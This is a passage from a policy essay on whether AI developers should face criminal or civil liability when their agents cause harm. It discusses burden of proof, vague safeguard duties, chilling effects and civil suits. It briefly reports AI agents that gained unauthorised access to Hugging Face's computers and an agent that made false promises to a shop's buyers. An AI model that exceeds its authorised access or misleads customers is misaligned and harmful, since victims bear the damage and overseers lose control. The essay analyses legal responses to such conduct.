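Making the defendant prove that it took care would also require a jury to convict a company it thought equally likely to have been careful or careless. American legislatures can sometimes put the burden of proof on the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove a defence that would reduce murder to manslaughter, because the defence didn't contradict anything the prosecution had to prove. Shifting the burden is easier to accept for a large company, which keeps the records and faces a fine, than for a person who might go to prison. If Murphy wants executives in prison, prosecutors should have to prove that the executives themselves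 were at least reckless.

### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

A developer can't comply with a duty to have "reasonable" safeguards unless it can work out which safeguards count. The industry's methods change every few months, and a jury might decide three years later that a precaution few companies used at the time had been essential.

Courts have heard similar complaints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), traders in turpentine argued that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, was too vague to enforce as a criminal statute because it punished only unreasonable restraints of trade. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out that people's fates often depend on whether they judge a question of degree correctly, as when a jury decides whether someone drove too dangerously.

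But most jurors have some idea of how people should drive, while very few know how to contain an AI agent. Banking law is a better model. Slabe notes that American banks commit a crime if they wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, which is what TD Bank admitted in 2024. "Adequate" is vague too, but regulators publish detailed rules on what it requires, and the failure must be wilful.

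In September 2026, AI industry executives signed a commitment at the White House that describes "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it directly. Under a negligence offence, however, a prosecutor could ask why a company had not taken precautions that its own chief executive had endorsed. Legislators could make the duty of care fairer by having a regulator publish a list of precautions and protecting companies that follow it.

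### Whether the threat of prosecution would stop useful work

Hawley's position is unusual in his party. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, and Trump has cited the same need in urging restraint on regulation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two earlier Hawley bills would set back American AI and the economy.

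This concern is Slabe's other reason for including a due-diligence defence. He contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves a single purpose, so discouraging some of it does society little harm. AI has far more uses, and a rule that convicted careful companies along with careless ones would discourage some good uses.

The defence would reassure a large laboratory more than a small firm. A laboratory can pay lawyers and testers to document everything it does, but a start-up with six employees may not know whether it has done enough, and may decide not to release a harmless product. A high threshold for harm would protect most start-ups, as would limiting the offence to agents with dangerous abilities, which the Hawley–Murphy bill roughly does.

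The value of what the law would discourage can also be exaggerated. If C had waited a week to fix the agent, the public would have been spared 400 false promises and lost nothing. The case for caution about punishing carelessness is stronger when delay would do real harm, for example with an agent that finds security flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

### Writing a law for one technology

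Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, objected that hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. If a law applies only to "AI agents", lawyers will argue about whether a program is one, and the definition may soon be out of date.

Courts have applied existing law to runaway software before. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had tried to limit how fast it spread, but he misjudged the rate, and it crashed computers across the United States. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, but nobody seems to have intended unauthorised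 access in 2026.

Congress could close the gap without mentioning AI, by punishing anyone who recklessly causes software of any kind to enter a computer without permission. But such a law might also cover a search company whose badly written program went past a login page. Limiting the offence to AI agents would exclude such cases. It may be better to cover all software but set a high threshold for harm, so that the law applies to an attack that shuts down a hospital whether or not the program counts as AI.

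### Whether civil claims would be enough

Lawmakers who don't want to create new crimes can make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compared this to letting parents sue the maker of a defective toy car, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). A year later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This would matter to a company like Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it.

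Some scholars would go further and impose strict liability. Gabriel Weil, whose work Slabe discusses, compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals, and would make developers pay for the damage it causes however careful they had been. Paul Ohm told senators they should impose strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to cyberattacks by AI agents. He also suggested letting victims sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent attacks them.

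These rules only work if somebody sues. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI but formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but it meant that no court examined OpenAI's precautions in a case between the two. Each of the phone shop's buyers may have lost only about $40, and few people would go to court over that. A regulator or a class action could collect the money for all of them.

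Slabe also argues that damages only move money from one party to another, while a criminal court can restrain a company, force it to reform and condemn what it did. Civil courts can also restrain companies and force them to reform. California has asked one to order changes at OpenAI, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes a similar effort in Florida's civil case. Only condemnation, and prison for individuals, require a prosecution. They are a weak reason to create a new crime for a shop that overlooked its agent's false promises, but a much better one for a company that ignored repeated warnings before its agents shut down a hospital.
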